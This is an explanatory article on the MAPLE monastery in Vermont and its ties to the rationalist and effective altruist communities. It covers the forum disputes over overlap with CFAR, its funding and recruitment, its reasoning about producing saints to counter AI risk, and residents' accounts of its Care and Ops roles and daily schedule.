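# MAPLE and the rationalist and effective altruist communities: who went, why, and what they reported

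## What MAPLE is and how closely it was tied to the two communities

The Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE) is a Buddhist-inspired training centre in rural northern Vermont. Trainees live together under a head teacher, Soryu Forall, meditate a great deal, and do most of the work of running the centre. Its purpose, as the name states, includes averting human extinction. From the late 2010s onward, this purpose attracted people from two overlapping communities that shared the concern. The rationalist community gathers around LessWrong, an internet forum whose members try to reason better and often worry about AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good. Some members visited MAPLE, some trained there for a month or two, and a few stayed for years. Several of them later wrote about it on the communities'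 forums.

Most of the evidence about these ties comes from what participants chose to write down. A three-year resident and a one-week guest saw different things, and some of the most confident statements about the ties come from people who never lived there.

### The monastery and its teacher

Forall founded the organisation in 2008, according to *Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE)*, a page on American Buddhism from the university William & Mary. The monastery that rationalists came to know may be somewhat younger. In *3 Cultural Infrastructure Ideas from MAPLE*, a LessWrong member who had moved in about six months earlier described it as "less than a decade old in its current form" and largely experimental.

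MapQuest's *Monastic Academy* lists the campus in Lowell, Vermont. Global Ecovillage Network's *MAPLE*, from a directory of intentional communities, lists 123 acres, solar panels, a large shared kitchen and a monthly fee of $2,500. Buddhist temples often live on food that neighbours donate, but William & Mary notes that MAPLE's members buy their own food and pay for their stay. Kyle Hubbard, a resident from 2020 to 2023 who published a long critical letter in 2026, wrote that most of the money nonetheless came from a handful of large donors, some of them residents. Forall chairs the board.

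MAPLE also had two branches. OAK, in California, closed in 2021. Willow, in Canada, had barely begun when its first trainees arrived in the spring of 2020.

People stay at MAPLE for anywhere from a week to many years. The shortest stay is a retreat of one or two weeks of mostly silent meditation, held about once a month. An apprenticeship is a short fixed programme, which lasted one or two months in the cases former trainees describe. Residents live at the monastery for longer and take on jobs such as accounting, admissions or running the kitchen. Some arrangements are more unusual. Herschel, a former resident who leaves his surname out of public discussion, spent six months as what MAPLE calls a "villager" and then worked for it remotely for a year. MAPLE has also taken in AI fellows. One of them, commenting in 2025 on a LessWrong post by Herschel, recalled spending the stay asking students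 why they thought the key was to cultivate the mind, but did not say what else the fellowship involved.

MAPLE is small. Hubbard found about thirty people in residence in May 2020, put the peak at about 35, and estimated in 2026 that only about 10 still lived there full time. Hubbard had left three years before making that last estimate, so it is based on contact with others and not on a head count. Hubbard also wrote that many hundreds of people had spent months or years at MAPLE, which implies high turnover for its size.

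Forall's standing is unusual by Zen conventions. According to William & Mary, he was ordained in 1998 under the Japanese Zen master Shodo Harada and then studied in Tibetan, Chinese and Indian monasteries. Herschel (2025) writes in *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community* that his permission to teach reportedly came through Shinzen Young, a well-known meditation teacher. He does not hold dharma transmission, a teacher's formal recognition of a successor in the lineage. Ordination requires only a commitment to the tradition, so he can be ordained without transmission, though one LessWrong reader at first thought the two facts conflicted.

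Informed people disagree about whether the gap matters. A Zen practitioner who had met Forall several times but never been to MAPLE replied to Herschel that it had put him off getting more involved, because transmission would have been some evidence that Forall deserved trust when things seemed to be going wrong. Herschel answered that it hardly matters to anyone outside the tradition, since every teacher has to demonstrate reliability anyway. He also pointed out that MAPLE is careful not to present itself as Zen, although he thinks it practises Rinzai, a Zen school, in spirit.

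### One sentence about CFAR

The most detailed public argument about MAPLE's ties to the rationalists took place on LessWrong in October 2021, and it began with a sentence in a post by Jessica Taylor. Taylor had worked from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes psychological breakdowns in the social circle around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops for the rationalist community. It mentions MAPLE once, in a passage on "debugging", the practice of working on one another's mental obstacles. Taylor recalled an atmosphere of psycho-spiritual development and wrote, without giving names or numbers, that there was "a significant degree of overlap" between people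 who had worked with or at CFAR and people at the Monastic Academy.

Duncan Sabien, a former CFAR staff member, replied that the claim of high interaction between the two organisations was false. Taylor kept her sentence but added a note directing readers to Sabien's comment and his estimate that interaction was fairly low despite some overlap in people.

She could do so without contradiction because she had written about people, while Sabien was mostly writing about whether organisations ran events together, endorsed each other, or talked at length in any official capacity. A fair number of a community's members can go to a monastery without its institutions having anything to do with the place. So it helps to consider each possible tie separately and ask how much anyone in the argument established about it.

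Renshin Lee, who had worked at CFAR and then trained at MAPLE, joined the thread as Ren and counted two former CFAR employees who had trained there, including themself. The other had done a two-month apprenticeship a couple of years after working at CFAR. Sabien believed that Ren had become substantially involved with MAPLE only after leaving CFAR, and had never presented it as the natural next step. To his knowledge, none of CFAR's past or present leaders had any substantial engagement with the monastery. Nobody in the exchange described anyone holding posts at both places at once. If Taylor's "worked with or at CFAR" meant employees, two people are weak evidence for "significant".

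Ren confirmed that some CFAR workshop alumni had trained at MAPLE or OAK as apprentices or residents, but objected to describing them as people who worked with CFAR, and noted that both organisations have a great many alumni. Sabien also recalled a small number out of CFAR's hundreds of alumni, and named Herschel and Alex Flint among those who became more fully involved.

Later accounts support this. Herschel was a resident from 2019 to 2021 and later spent time as a villager and as a remote worker. Trinley Goldenberg first met the rationalists through an invitation to a CFAR workshop, and by November 2026 had been a resident for more than five years and had served as Head of Operations (Goldenberg 2026, *The Case for MAPLE*).

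Sabien's "small number" could have been a large share of MAPLE's residents, even though it was small relative to CFAR. Five people would be a tiny fraction of several hundred workshop alumni but a sixth of the residents in a house of thirty, and one of them might be running operations. Neither Taylor nor her critics counted what share of MAPLE's residents had come through LessWrong, CFAR or EA, so the size of this effect is a guess. But it would explain how an observer of the monastery could see a rationalist presence that someone at CFAR barely noticed.

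Visits were more common but were a weaker sign of a close tie. Ren wrote that people close to CFAR came from time to time, perhaps for about a week. Sabien thought a couple of people in or near CFAR's circle had gone for a meditation retreat or two and written favourably about it. He mentioned Abram Demski and Qiaochu Yuan but warned that he was not certain.

Press coverage suggests a similar interest among AI researchers. Annie Lowrey profiled Forall for The Atlantic in *The Monk Who Thinks the World Is Ending*. According to the blurb for the audio version, she says "a number of important researchers" believe it matters what a monk in remote Vermont thinks about AI. The French weekly Courrier international reprinted the article in August 2023 as *États-Unis. Le moine qui attend un "dieu de l'IA"*, with a summary saying that many experts listen to Forall and attend retreats at his monastery.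 The summary gives no number, but the article is evidence from outside the forums that people working on AI took an interest in Forall and that some of them went to Vermont. It is not evidence that their employers had any arrangement with MAPLE.

Sabien and Ren had both been on CFAR's staff and might have wanted to keep its name away from a controversial monastery, particularly under a post that accused CFAR's own circle of cult-like behaviour. But they agreed on almost every detail, even though Sabien disapproved of MAPLE and Ren had trained there. Sabien admitted that he was somewhat out of the loop by early 2019, just before several of the known residents arrived, but another commenter, who had been more involved with CFAR than Sabien from 2019 on, said that his account sounded correct.

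Ren thought that MAPLE's worldview was pretty far from the rationalists' and that Taylor's sentence about overlap insinuated something without arguing for it. But Ren also said Taylor's intuition about MAPLE was "not entirely off", because the monastery gave off "the same smells" as the groups she was criticising. Ren thought it was worth a second look, too, that by their count three former CFAR staff had turned to traditional religion. These points concern resemblance rather than contact, since two groups can share a taste for intense self-improvement and a mission to save the world while having few dealings with each other. Taylor's post was mainly about that sort of resemblance, and she had used a claim about personnel to suggest it.

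### Money, endorsement and recruitment

Institutional support would be the most consequential tie, since followers of a trusted organisation take its grant or endorsement as a sign that a place is worth their time. Sabien knew of no such support from CFAR, and he recalled no joint events, shared advertising, endorsements or pattern of either group passing members to the other. He estimated that even the weakest of CFAR's real partnerships was about ten times as substantial as its connection with MAPLE. One of his comparisons was with Leverage Research, a Bay Area group whose former members had just begun to describe psychological harm there. He wrote that Anna Salamon, who had led CFAR, had spent a fair number of hours talking with MAPLE people, though far fewer than with people from Leverage or from the main EA and LessWrong organisations.

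Ren wrote that some of that contact came from applying for EA grants, which had put MAPLE and OAK in touch with people such as Salamon. Ren did not name the funders or say whether the applications succeeded.

One EA grant from that year went to someone with a MAPLE connection. Flint, who was involved with the monastery, was also an independent researcher in AI alignment. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *July 2021* (2021) that the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grant-maker concerned with humanity's long-run prospects, awarded him $80,000 for "independent research into the nature of optimization, knowledge, and agency". Oliver Habryka, who wrote the entry, considered Flint's work among the best that independent researchers had produced, and valued it for clarifying problems that the field had stated vaguely and for exposing the assumptions behind them. The grant went to Flint personally,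 for research unrelated to meditation or monastic training, and the entry does not mention MAPLE.

MAPLE received no grant in that round. Bergal and colleagues list eighteen grantees, and the monastery is not one of them. The eighteen published sums add up exactly to the round's total of $982,469, so no award went unlisted. This does not rule out grants from other rounds or other funders. The fund had just made public reports optional for its grantees, so even a complete search of its published grants could miss one. It remains unknown whether any of the applications Ren mentioned succeeded.

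There is much better evidence that MAPLE was interested in the rationalists than that rationalist institutions were interested in MAPLE. Sabien remembered MAPLE marketing itself to rationalists. He said that he and another former staff member, Davis Kingsley, objected strongly both to the marketing and to MAPLE's claim to be an effective charity, or a group that was really helping to save the world. In 2021, a former OAK apprentice posted *An Open Letter to the Monastic Academy and community members* on LessWrong because, she wrote, the Monastic Academy "actively recruits" from that community. She and Sabien were both critics, so they had reason to describe outreach as recruitment.

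On its Service Program page, MAPLE lists the qualities it looks for in applicants, starting with deep concern about "the existential risks facing life on earth" and a belief that action is urgent. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The term was already common on LessWrong and in EA, and a reader from either community would have recognised the description.

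## Why people worried about existential risk went there

MAPLE looks for applicants who are concerned about existential risk, have "already achieved a lot in the world", and have concluded that this is not enough. They should be open to transforming their lives entirely and feel "a desperation to achieve awakening". This would have appealed to someone who already worked on preventing human extinction and doubted that the work was succeeding. MAPLE offered such a person the idea that part of the obstacle was the state of mind of the people trying to help.

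In a 2026 comment on Hubbard's letter, *The high control dynamics at MAPLE*, Herschel recalled that rationalists took a sympathetic interest in MAPLE around 2019 because its stance seemed reasonable given what they already believed. Hubbard arrived in 2020, hoping to meet society's problems with more clarity and compassion. Another trainee, who had been organising EA groups since 2018, joined Willow in April 2020 and wrote on the EA Forum in 2026 that MAPLE had an "EA-friendly mission". This trainee compared EA's question of how to do the most good with the question in the monastery's morning chant of how to give one's life "completely to great love for the benefit of all beings".

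A former director of admissions at MAPLE gave a less flattering explanation, which a reader quoted in the discussion under *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*. The former director said most people came because they had nowhere else to go, or because they saw in Forall an authority they lacked in themselves. The remark is about everyone MAPLE attracted, not only rationalists, but the former director's job was to assess applicants. The other accounts could also be true, since a person can find an argument convincing and still be looking for someone to follow.

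Hubbard writes that MAPLE used to present itself as a "vow accelerator", where trainees would grow up and then leave to carry out their vow, or purpose in life. Forall lectured on climate change, species extinction and the collapse of society, and increasingly on AI. In spring 2023 he abruptly rewrote the curriculum and the mission, narrowing the focus to AI and the creation of a superintelligence that would "turn the world into a monastery". Some residents and leaders questioned both the aim and the way he had imposed it. Hubbard recalls that the leadership responded with a two-hour evening exercise in which residents silently felt their feelings about the change, and that Forall told them their job was to execute decisions, not to contribute to them.

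The date of this turn rests on Hubbard's account, but press coverage is consistent with it. The French summary of Lowrey's article, from August 2023, says Forall wanted to create an "enlightened AI". MAPLE was therefore offering rationalists who visited in 2019 something different from what it offered four years later. They could train there and take what they learned back to whatever work they thought important.

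### The argument for producing saints

Herschel set out MAPLE's reasoning in *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community* because he thought critics should address its strategy, and not only the ways in which it offended secular taste. He told one commenter that he did not endorse the model, "maybe at all". His version is a former resident's reconstruction and not an official statement, but it is the fullest one on the forums. It runs roughly as follows:

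1. The race to build more powerful AI will most likely end in human extinction, although nobody wants that.
2. Existing incentives push everyone towards this outcome, so escaping it, and building a way out for others, takes a very unusual kind of virtue and skill.
3. Monasteries produce outstanding virtue in a small but fairly consistent minority of their monks.
4. The existing monastic traditions are conservative and premodern, so they will not take on a danger of this kind.
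5. It is therefore worth building a new sort of monastery to train saints who can grasp existential risk, even at some cost to the people it trains.

By a saint Herschel means someone whose virtue is recognisable to people outside the saint's own tradition.

He dismissed the counterarguments he had seen about the danger from AI, writing that they smelled "like cope". A commenter replied with links to arguments that, in the commenter's view, did address the technical claims, and the thread did not settle the matter. But MAPLE's case does not depend on extinction being the most likely outcome, because a one-in-ten chance would justify a search for unusual remedies almost as well. Readers who already took that chance seriously could accept that AI was dangerous, so the Point did little to distinguish MAPLE from any other project aimed at AI risk.

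The claim about saints is more distinctive. Herschel observes that people invented monasticism independently at least three times, complete with robes, chanting and vows of poverty, and that some of these institutions have lasted for millennia, and infers that something about it must be "working". But a practice can spread and endure without doing its participants any good. The same commenter replied that people have also invented oppressive institutions hundreds of times.

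The commenter also suspected that religion shapes both the monastery and the public's idea of virtue. A monk who spends his whole life apart from other people may seem holy only because the culture has taught everyone to see him that way. Herschel had partly anticipated this. He granted that laypeople learn to venerate their own culture's saints, but pointed out that modern readers can recognise the virtue of monks from cultures very different from their own. That is some evidence, but it is weaker than it looks, because a reader raised among Christian ideas of renunciation already has preconceptions about a Buddhist monk. It also does not show that training made the monks virtuous, since unusually good people may be the ones who enter monasteries and stay.

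A different commenter, who had read about five posts and threads on MAPLE and described themself as one of the least informed people present, doubted that a school could do this at all. The commenter argued that very inspiring people had hardly ever begun as students at an institution meant to make them inspiring. Herschel replied that many religious leaders trained in established institutions, and that musicians get coaching in all aspects of performance, not just their instrument. His examples refute the general objection, but they do not show that an institution can teach sainthood. The commenter had already allowed that rationality, which CFAR tried to teach, was a more plausible subject.

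Few people disputed the complaint that older monasteries are too conservative, but it weakens the claim it is meant to support. The evidence that monasteries produce saints comes from old institutions with long-established methods. MAPLE is young, its teacher lacks formal transmission, and it set out to do something those institutions had not attempted. It kept some of their techniques, including short sleep and intense demands from peers and an abbot, which Herschel describes as common to monastic traditions in East and West. But the techniques' record elsewhere cannot establish whether they still produce saints under a new teacher and for a new purpose.

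### From virtue to influence

The commenter who doubted schools for inspiration thought the larger problem was that even a monastery full of saints would need some way to affect the AI race, and that MAPLE's graduates would not be famous, powerful or especially skilled. Herschel replied that MAPLE hoped to get people enlightened and then have them do some combination of three things.

They might use their wisdom to solve technical alignment, which seemed to him "mostly just silly". They might bring it into the technology industry and purify the industry's culture from within, which he thought perhaps more plausible but still not at all likely. Or they might "somehow" resolve the incentives of the race at home and between countries, though he gave no plan for this. Elsewhere in the post he wrote that people at MAPLE, probably with the exception of one AI researcher, did not understand AI,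 or perhaps even the incentives behind it, well enough to act usefully among researchers or in politics.

MAPLE often cites the Quakers' influence on the abolition of slavery as a historical example. Herschel was sceptical of that, too. It seemed to him that most religious revivals of the past two centuries had produced little more than a few decades of fervour among their members, and he suspected that economic incentives explained much of what successful movements appear to have achieved. Even if those movements deserved the credit, he saw no plausible case that MAPLE could do anything comparable in the time available.

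The appeal to incentives makes this gap harder to close. If everyone races because anyone who stops will lose to someone who does not, a virtuous engineer who resigns changes very little, because the employer hires another. Virtue matters more in someone who leads a laboratory or a government, because that person's decisions can change other people's incentives. MAPLE asks for natural leaders who have already achieved a lot, so it might hope to recruit people who already have influence rather than help others gain it. But Hubbard describes a community of people in their twenties and thirties, some financially insecure and dependent on MAPLE for housing and food.

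A similar dispute followed when the mathematician Joshua Meyers (2026) explained why he went. In *Taking a break from math to do monastic training*, he told an online forum for category theorists that category theory, a highly abstract branch of mathematics, could supply new foundations for science and technology that would stop humans destroying the biosphere. He also warned that doing this work badly could produce something worse than the present system, and said he had entered monastic training to make his mind fit for the work. His claim is more modest than Herschel's, since he already had a technical project and wanted training as a precaution against misusing it.

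A member writing as V Slicer replied that the underlying problems are not technical. In V Slicer's view, people are stuck in arrangements that no one can improve by acting alone, and better tools can entrench them. V Slicer gave the example of Uchiyama Gudō, a Japanese Zen priest who criticised Buddhist leaders for using karma to justify low social position. His sect removed his status as a priest and restored it only in 1993, long after his death. The case supports MAPLE's view that established orders are conservative, but it also shows how little one admirable priest could do against his own institution. Meyers answered that ideology and social relations depend on each other, and that change should start with ideology because people can choose freely there. He did not explain how enough people would come to make that choice.

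By 2026 some critics were asking whether MAPLE's methods suited its goals. In the comments on Kyle Hubbard's letter, a LessWrong member, Linch, argued that the dynamics Hubbard described could not plausibly lead to good research on AI safety, or to progress on most intellectual work. Linch thought the same would be true if MAPLE's real aim was something else, such as devising an alternative political system. Another reader asked what the plan for a superintelligence had been, including whether MAPLE meant to hire AI researchers or buy clusters of chips, and over what period. Any group that announced such a goal could expect these questions, but the answers don't appear in Herschel's three routes or in Hubbard's description of the 2023 turn.

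### A religion for people who work with AI

In the discussion of Herschel's post, a former AI fellow at MAPLE offered a better answer to the problem of influence. The fellow said MAPLE was designing an ideology strong enough to spread among people who already had power or soon would, so its own trainees would not need to become powerful. The fellow called this designing "a trustworthy religion" and said MAPLE was still at the design stage and not yet trying to grow.

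The intended converts are "cyborgs", people who build AI so closely into their work that it becomes an extension of their minds. The fellow assumed that AI would erode human control gradually rather than suddenly. In that future, the cyborgs become more competent than everyone else. They also become lonely and confused as chatbots take over intimacy and algorithms take over judgement, and they look for a new account of what matters. Humanity's future then depends on how compassionate they are. Religion matters in this account because it is how people coordinate in large numbers, and the AI race is partly a failure to coordinate.

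The fellow offered this as a personal interpretation and thought MAPLE's online course was probably more accurate. It does supply the missing explanation of how a monastery could change the world, but it also assumes that change will be slow enough for a religion to spread, and that the most capable users of AI will want one from a small monastery in Vermont. Another commenter on the same post, who had watched some of Forall's videos, gave a reason to doubt that these people would want it. The commenter said Forall credited secular humanism with ruling the world, but described it in a way its adherents would not recognise and showed no curiosity about why anyone found it compelling. Herschel largely agreed that Forall was poor at this, which is a serious weakness in someone who hopes to convert secular technologists.

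People at MAPLE have stated the idea more strongly. In 2026, the trainee who came from EA reported that the community was then teaching that "The whole of the AI problem is religious", and so the whole of the solution is too. According to this teaching, MAPLE was making a new religion to guide AI, founded on what the Buddha discovered, and monasteries had historically done such work best. Hubbard describes a doctrine for insiders, developed after he left, in which only MAPLE can cultivate the collective mind needed to create a "cyborg guru" that would lead other AI minds towards wisdom. He adds that Forall claimed to have contacted the collective mind of the world's AI systems in deep meditation. Goldenberg, the former head of operations, objected that Hubbard was presenting the idea as mystical. Hubbard agreed that one can discuss collective AI minds without mysticism, but maintained that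 Forall's claim to have contacted one was plainly mystical.

If "religion" includes any shared view of what is worth wanting, then the AI problem is partly religious, because the people who build AI act on such a view. But the problem is not wholly religious, because an AI system can fail to do what its designers intend even when their intentions are good, and changing their religion would not fix that.

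### Knowing what is good

An argument by Renshin Lee, the former CFAR employee who trained at MAPLE, avoids some of these problems because it concerns what to aim for. Lee had spoken with serious mathematicians who thought they had a promising approach to alignment, but Lee considered them as confused as most modern people about what is good. Lee argued that neither mathematics nor better models of society would correct this confusion, because people can use both for good or ill. Lee wrote on LessWrong that MAPLE existed to help answer the question of what is good and to help people describe the answer in mathematics.

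The first half of this argument holds up well, because a perfect method for making AI pursue a chosen goal would still leave someone to choose the goal. The second half is that MAPLE is especially able to help. Lee claimed a significant advantage over "pretty much all of Western philosophy". When a reader asked why, Lee called it a bold claim that was easier to show than to tell, and invited the reader to Vermont. The reader accepted that some Eastern insights had yet to reach the Western mainstream, but thought that what is good depends heavily on material circumstances, so old answers stop applying as circumstances change. Lee conceded that this made the task harder and did not claim that MAPLE was anywhere close to resolving it.

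Lee, writing as Unreal in *All of Unreal's Comments + Replies*, also drew on the record of religions. Lee argued that wisdom resolves the problems that intelligence creates, and that religious institutions did not invent nuclear weapons and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence, whereas secular institutions accept a real chance of extinction in order to build it. Eli Tyre, another LessWrong member, agreed that religions mostly do not cause existential risk, but thought this was because they are bad at organising intellectual work. Tyre argued that a bully too weak to hurt anyone is still a bully, and wanted to know which institutions would behave well if they had power, because those are the ones worth learning from or deferring to. The objection matters for any plan to put a religion in charge of guiding AI, since that religion would then have power.

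Lee's position also requires that there be a truth about goodness that meditators can find. One participant in those exchanges held that moral sentences are neither true nor false, in which case MAPLE could have no expertise in them. Lee held that there is a truth, that it can be described, and that people reach it by dropping every conceptual scheme. But Lee also thought that every scheme is ultimately inadequate, including one built after the insight to express it. This is hard to reconcile with the hope of putting the answer into mathematics, which is an exacting conceptual scheme. Lee's view was hard to convey even in ordinary language. When Ben Pace tried to restate it, Lee scored parts of the attempt at two and three out of ten. The former AI fellow, who was sympathetic, wanted to see tests that could prove such claims wrong.

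### What the mission could excuse

The last step in Herschel's reconstruction troubled readers most. He wrote in his post that when the stakes are this high, people should be more willing to accept harm to those who take part, especially modest harm. Special forces soldiers come out traumatised, he argued, and no reasonable person calls that unacceptable under all circumstances. Hubbard reports that Forall once asked a roomful of residents what share of students it would be acceptable to traumatise, suggesting 20, 50 or 100 per cent. Herschel was not there and said such talk was not yet part of MAPLE's rhetoric in his time, but he recognised the point as the one he had made himself.

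A commenter called the pattern "Pascal's abuser", after Pascal's wager, in which an enormous prize outweighs a tiny chance of winning it. The abuser does something obviously harmful and justifies it by citing a tiny chance that it will save the world. Since almost any act has some chance of doing that, this reasoning can justify almost anything. Herschel at first felt that this was a straw man, then admitted that it might be a hole in his explanation and that he might be wrong.

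He suggested that MAPLE might instead be inviting people to attempt something very hard, in which a few succeed enormously and the typical result is burnout and some psychological damage, as in competitive bodybuilding or founding a company. This is a better argument because it rests on the participant's consent. Herschel had written that MAPLE is fairly careful to get informed consent, but he added in an edit that it does not tell people that damage is the typical result. The Monastic Academy's application page helps to reconcile the two remarks. It warns off people who are in a vulnerable period or uncomfortable with intense training. This presents the danger as a risk to people unsuited to the programme, so an applicant who felt resilient could read the page and expect to be fine.

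The high stakes may also be a reason not to accept the harm. As another commenter on Herschel's post pointed out, they should make everyone extra careful about bad things happening to people who want to save the world. If those people are scarce and their work matters, each one who leaves MAPLE unable to function is a loss to the cause that justified the training. They may be unusually willing to accept harm for the sake of that cause. A reader of Hubbard's letter argued that learning about AI risk often disrupts people's belief that they should have rest and free time, and their confidence that ordinary morality still applies.

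The commenter who had doubted schools for inspiration proposed that MAPLE stop promising people an enormous impact and appeal to those who had always thought about joining a monastery and happened to care about existential risk. A group that recruited this way would probably be more relaxed, and more alarmed when it found that it was hurting someone. It would also have to justify itself by what the training did for the people who took it.

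## What residents and visitors say they gained

The most detailed favourable account is the LessWrong post about MAPLE's cultural infrastructure, which a resident wrote roughly six months after moving in. The author had a history of depression, had spent countless hours struggling to get out of bed, and had never managed to exercise regularly as an adult. At MAPLE both problems largely went away. Most of the post describes how MAPLE was organised, because the author hoped other communities would borrow from it. It is more useful than an ordinary testimonial because it specifies which arrangements the author credits with which benefits.

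### Care and Ops

Everyone who lives at MAPLE has several roles. Some are routine, such as bookkeeping or posting mealtime announcements on Slack. Ops and Care are more important. The person in the Ops role runs the schedule and enforces the rules, which often means telling people to be on time. The person in the Care role watches over the group's physical and emotional health.

Most hours at MAPLE are scheduled, but the person in the Care role can take a struggling resident aside to talk during work, ask for a later wake-up, or propose a day off for the group to relax or work through its feelings. On such days residents went bowling, visited a waterfall, and did a lot of Circling, a conversation exercise in which people describe what they notice in themselves and each other. An assistant also talks with struggling residents, partly so that they can choose whom to confide in.

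The author had held the Care role for a few months, so they were partly describing their own work. They would not normally have spent much energy tracking how a whole group was doing, because they could have done little about it. The role gave them permission to pay attention and some ways to act on what they saw.

MAPLE keeps the two roles apart because people open up more easily to someone who doesn't also correct them. The author still saw rules as compatible with care, and noticed that people struggled more when the person in the Ops role failed to keep the structure firm and predictable.

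This division protects a resident only if Care can get the rules changed. According to the post, Care can request changes, which does not guarantee them. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who needs more sleep and more particular food than most people, wrote in *Me and Monastic Academy* (2020) that the Care person had assured her before a retreat that she would be fine, but that she was not fine.

When talks are not enough, MAPLE can set up a support committee of three people who have the time and whom the resident feels comfortable with. They meet with the resident about once a week to discuss what would help, such as reminders to avoid caffeine, someone to keep the resident exercising, or help finding a therapist. They also tell the resident what needs to change, such as chatting during silent periods or napping during work. The committee has no fixed end date, and the Executive Director follows its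 progress. If nothing improves after perhaps three to six months, MAPLE may ask the resident to leave.

The author liked this as a middle course between an employer who tells people to improve or leave and a community that calls itself supportive but leaves it to the struggling person to ask for help. However, the post's example is an imaginary resident called Bob, and the author could only hope that most committees succeed. A committee also gives the leadership a close view of someone at their weakest, and how safe that is depends on the leadership.

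### The schedule

Everyone followed the same timetable five and a half days a week. Chanting started at 4:40 a.m., meditation at 5:30, exercise at 7:00 and breakfast at 8:05, followed by work. The middle of the day was more flexible, and the day ended with more chanting at 8:30 p.m. On Sundays the residents went into town to run an event, and Mondays were off-schedule.

The author thought the schedule helped mainly by removing decisions. They no longer lay in bed wondering whether to get up now or later, and found themselves putting on socks without thinking about it. They exercised every morning whatever their mood, although on some days they only stretched or did Tai Chi, and their stamina improved noticeably. On a forum whose members put a lot of effort into analysing and fixing their own habits, the author reported that all this had worked better than years of trying to solve the problem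 by introspection.

The schedule also made it easier to notice who was in trouble. Everyone is supposed to be slightly early for everything, so a resident who starts to arrive a minute late stands out. When the author looked into such cases, they often found a mother in hospital or a flare-up of chronic pain, and they learned to treat lateness as a reason for more compassion. Hubbard, however, recalls in *The high control dynamics at MAPLE* that the head monk publicly called out anyone who was thirty seconds late. Both accounts can be true, because enforcing the rules and offering sympathy were separate jobs, but a late resident might be called out without ever receiving sympathy.

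Finally, the shared timetable creates common knowledge, because everyone sees who turned up and knows that the others saw it too. If a resident walks in late, nobody can dispute it afterwards, and the group doesn't need to discuss it. The author suspected that this also made the timetable easier to follow, since skipping exercise is harder when other people notice.

One reader of the post who knew Zen practice found much of this familiar. Zen monasteries have a *jisha*, who attends the abbot and looks after the monks, the guests and the sick, and a *jiki*, who directs the students' movements and punishes lapses. They are traditionally thought of as the mother and father of the community. MAPLE had dropped the gendered parts and, the reader supposed, most of the slaps and blows. The fixed day is also traditional. Monasteries remove as many decisions as they can because making them can disturb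 deep concentration in meditation, a reason the author had not mentioned. Arrangements that the author had thought experimental therefore have a much longer record, at least as ways of running a monastery.

Another reader had a friend who came back from MAPLE and said that the bedtime rules left a choice between sleeping and reading, so the friend went to sleep. The reader wanted something similar for exercise but saw little point in going for that reason, because they didn't expect to keep the habit after leaving. The post's author wrote that getting up easily had carried over "somewhat" to their days off, but that they do not exercise when left to their own devices.

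Nor was this reader hopeful about rebuilding the schedule elsewhere. Several group houses had tried shared morning meditation, and each attempt had gradually lapsed. The reader asked which parts of MAPLE's system were doing the work, and the author suggested these:

- honest publicity, which attracts people who will fit and lets the others pass by, with short trial visits for anyone unsure;
- a purpose larger than the members' own health, because few people will keep giving up sleep just to exercise;
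- a few capable leaders who divide the important roles, one of whom has the final say but seldom uses it;
- commitments, preferably in writing, which the leaders themselves visibly take seriously;
- daily feedback, kindly given;
- money from outside donors, unlike at Dragon Army, a rationalist group house where Duncan Sabien seemed to carry most of the cost.

The author suspected that feedback worked so well at MAPLE because meditation made people less defensive, and that a house that copied only the feedback would benefit less from it. The reader thought the main constraint was leadership, since competent people are rare. The habits on the list are also hard to separate from the rest of monastic life. A higher purpose, written commitments and one person with the last word help get people out of bed at 4:40, but they also make it harder for anyone to object.

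### Worth and output

The conversation about leadership turned to how people learn to lead. One commenter said that practice requires a lot of low-stakes, throwaway work, but the EA and rationalist mindsets lead people to choose high-stakes projects and see whatever they produce as potentially very important. Another thought this was truer of EA, because rationalists leave more room to explore ideas out of interest.

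The author replied that people at MAPLE practised at low stakes all day long, and that MAPLE's mission to save the world did not determine who deserved care or who belonged. The author thought rationalists and effective altruists too easily tied their sense of worth to their output, and had been startled to feel that the two were separate. The author now felt more grounded and self-confident, took things less personally, and believed the change was permanent.

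Someone who had been at MAPLE for six months was well placed to report the relief but not to judge whether it would last. There is also some reason to doubt that MAPLE valued residents unconditionally. According to Hubbard, Forall ranked residents by trustworthiness, and the ranking determined who got leadership positions and who could go on the long solitary retreats that many of them coveted. A newcomer worn out by questions about impact might notice that a community had stopped measuring people by what they produced well before noticing that it had started measuring them by something else.

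### From organising EA to mopping floors

The EA organiser who joined Willow in April 2020 wrote the EA Forum post in 2026, during a seasonal stay of a few months at MAPLE. This trainee had ordained as a monk at a different monastery in December 2024. In the post, the trainee thanks EA, Buddhism and MAPLE, each for something different.

The trainee had been finishing a degree in philosophy and psychology and gaming all night before EA gave them a direction, and they started organising because of the question of how to do the most good. Over about three years of funded community building, they ran events, supported a team that put on an AI Safety Camp, and helped people find jobs and start projects.

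They learned from Buddhism to live with a question that has no fixed answer. During the pandemic they had hosted an online event to bring EA and Buddhism together, and were so nervous about doing justice to both that they fainted during it. They now blame a lack of humility. They describe humility as the skill of making mistakes, falling low and getting up again.

The trainee says they learned at MAPLE that intention comes before everything a person does. The first words they remember Forall saying to them were "The mop is too dry." He was right, because the mop was pushing the dirt around instead of picking it up. The trainee came to believe that what someone intends while mopping decides whether the dirt gets picked up, moved around or left behind, and that the same is true of all other work. They apply this even to mathematics, arguing that choosing to use a formal system is itself an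 intention, often an unnoticed one, even if the system seems to work the same way whatever its user intends.

The point about mathematics is reasonable, since a proof is valid whoever writes it, but somebody still chose what to prove. The mop is a less convincing example because anyone could have added the water it needed without examining their mind, although someone paying attention would presumably have noticed sooner.

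The trainee's post says their EA years produced events, a camp and jobs for other people. They report that monastic training widened their circle of ethical care and made their actions more skilful, and that they did some work helping a teacher set up Willow during those years. The post doesn't mention anyone outside the monastery who benefited from the training. It closes with the teaching that the AI problem is religious. The trainee did not expect a forum post to convey what their interactions with Forall had meant to them.

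### A safe place to doubt

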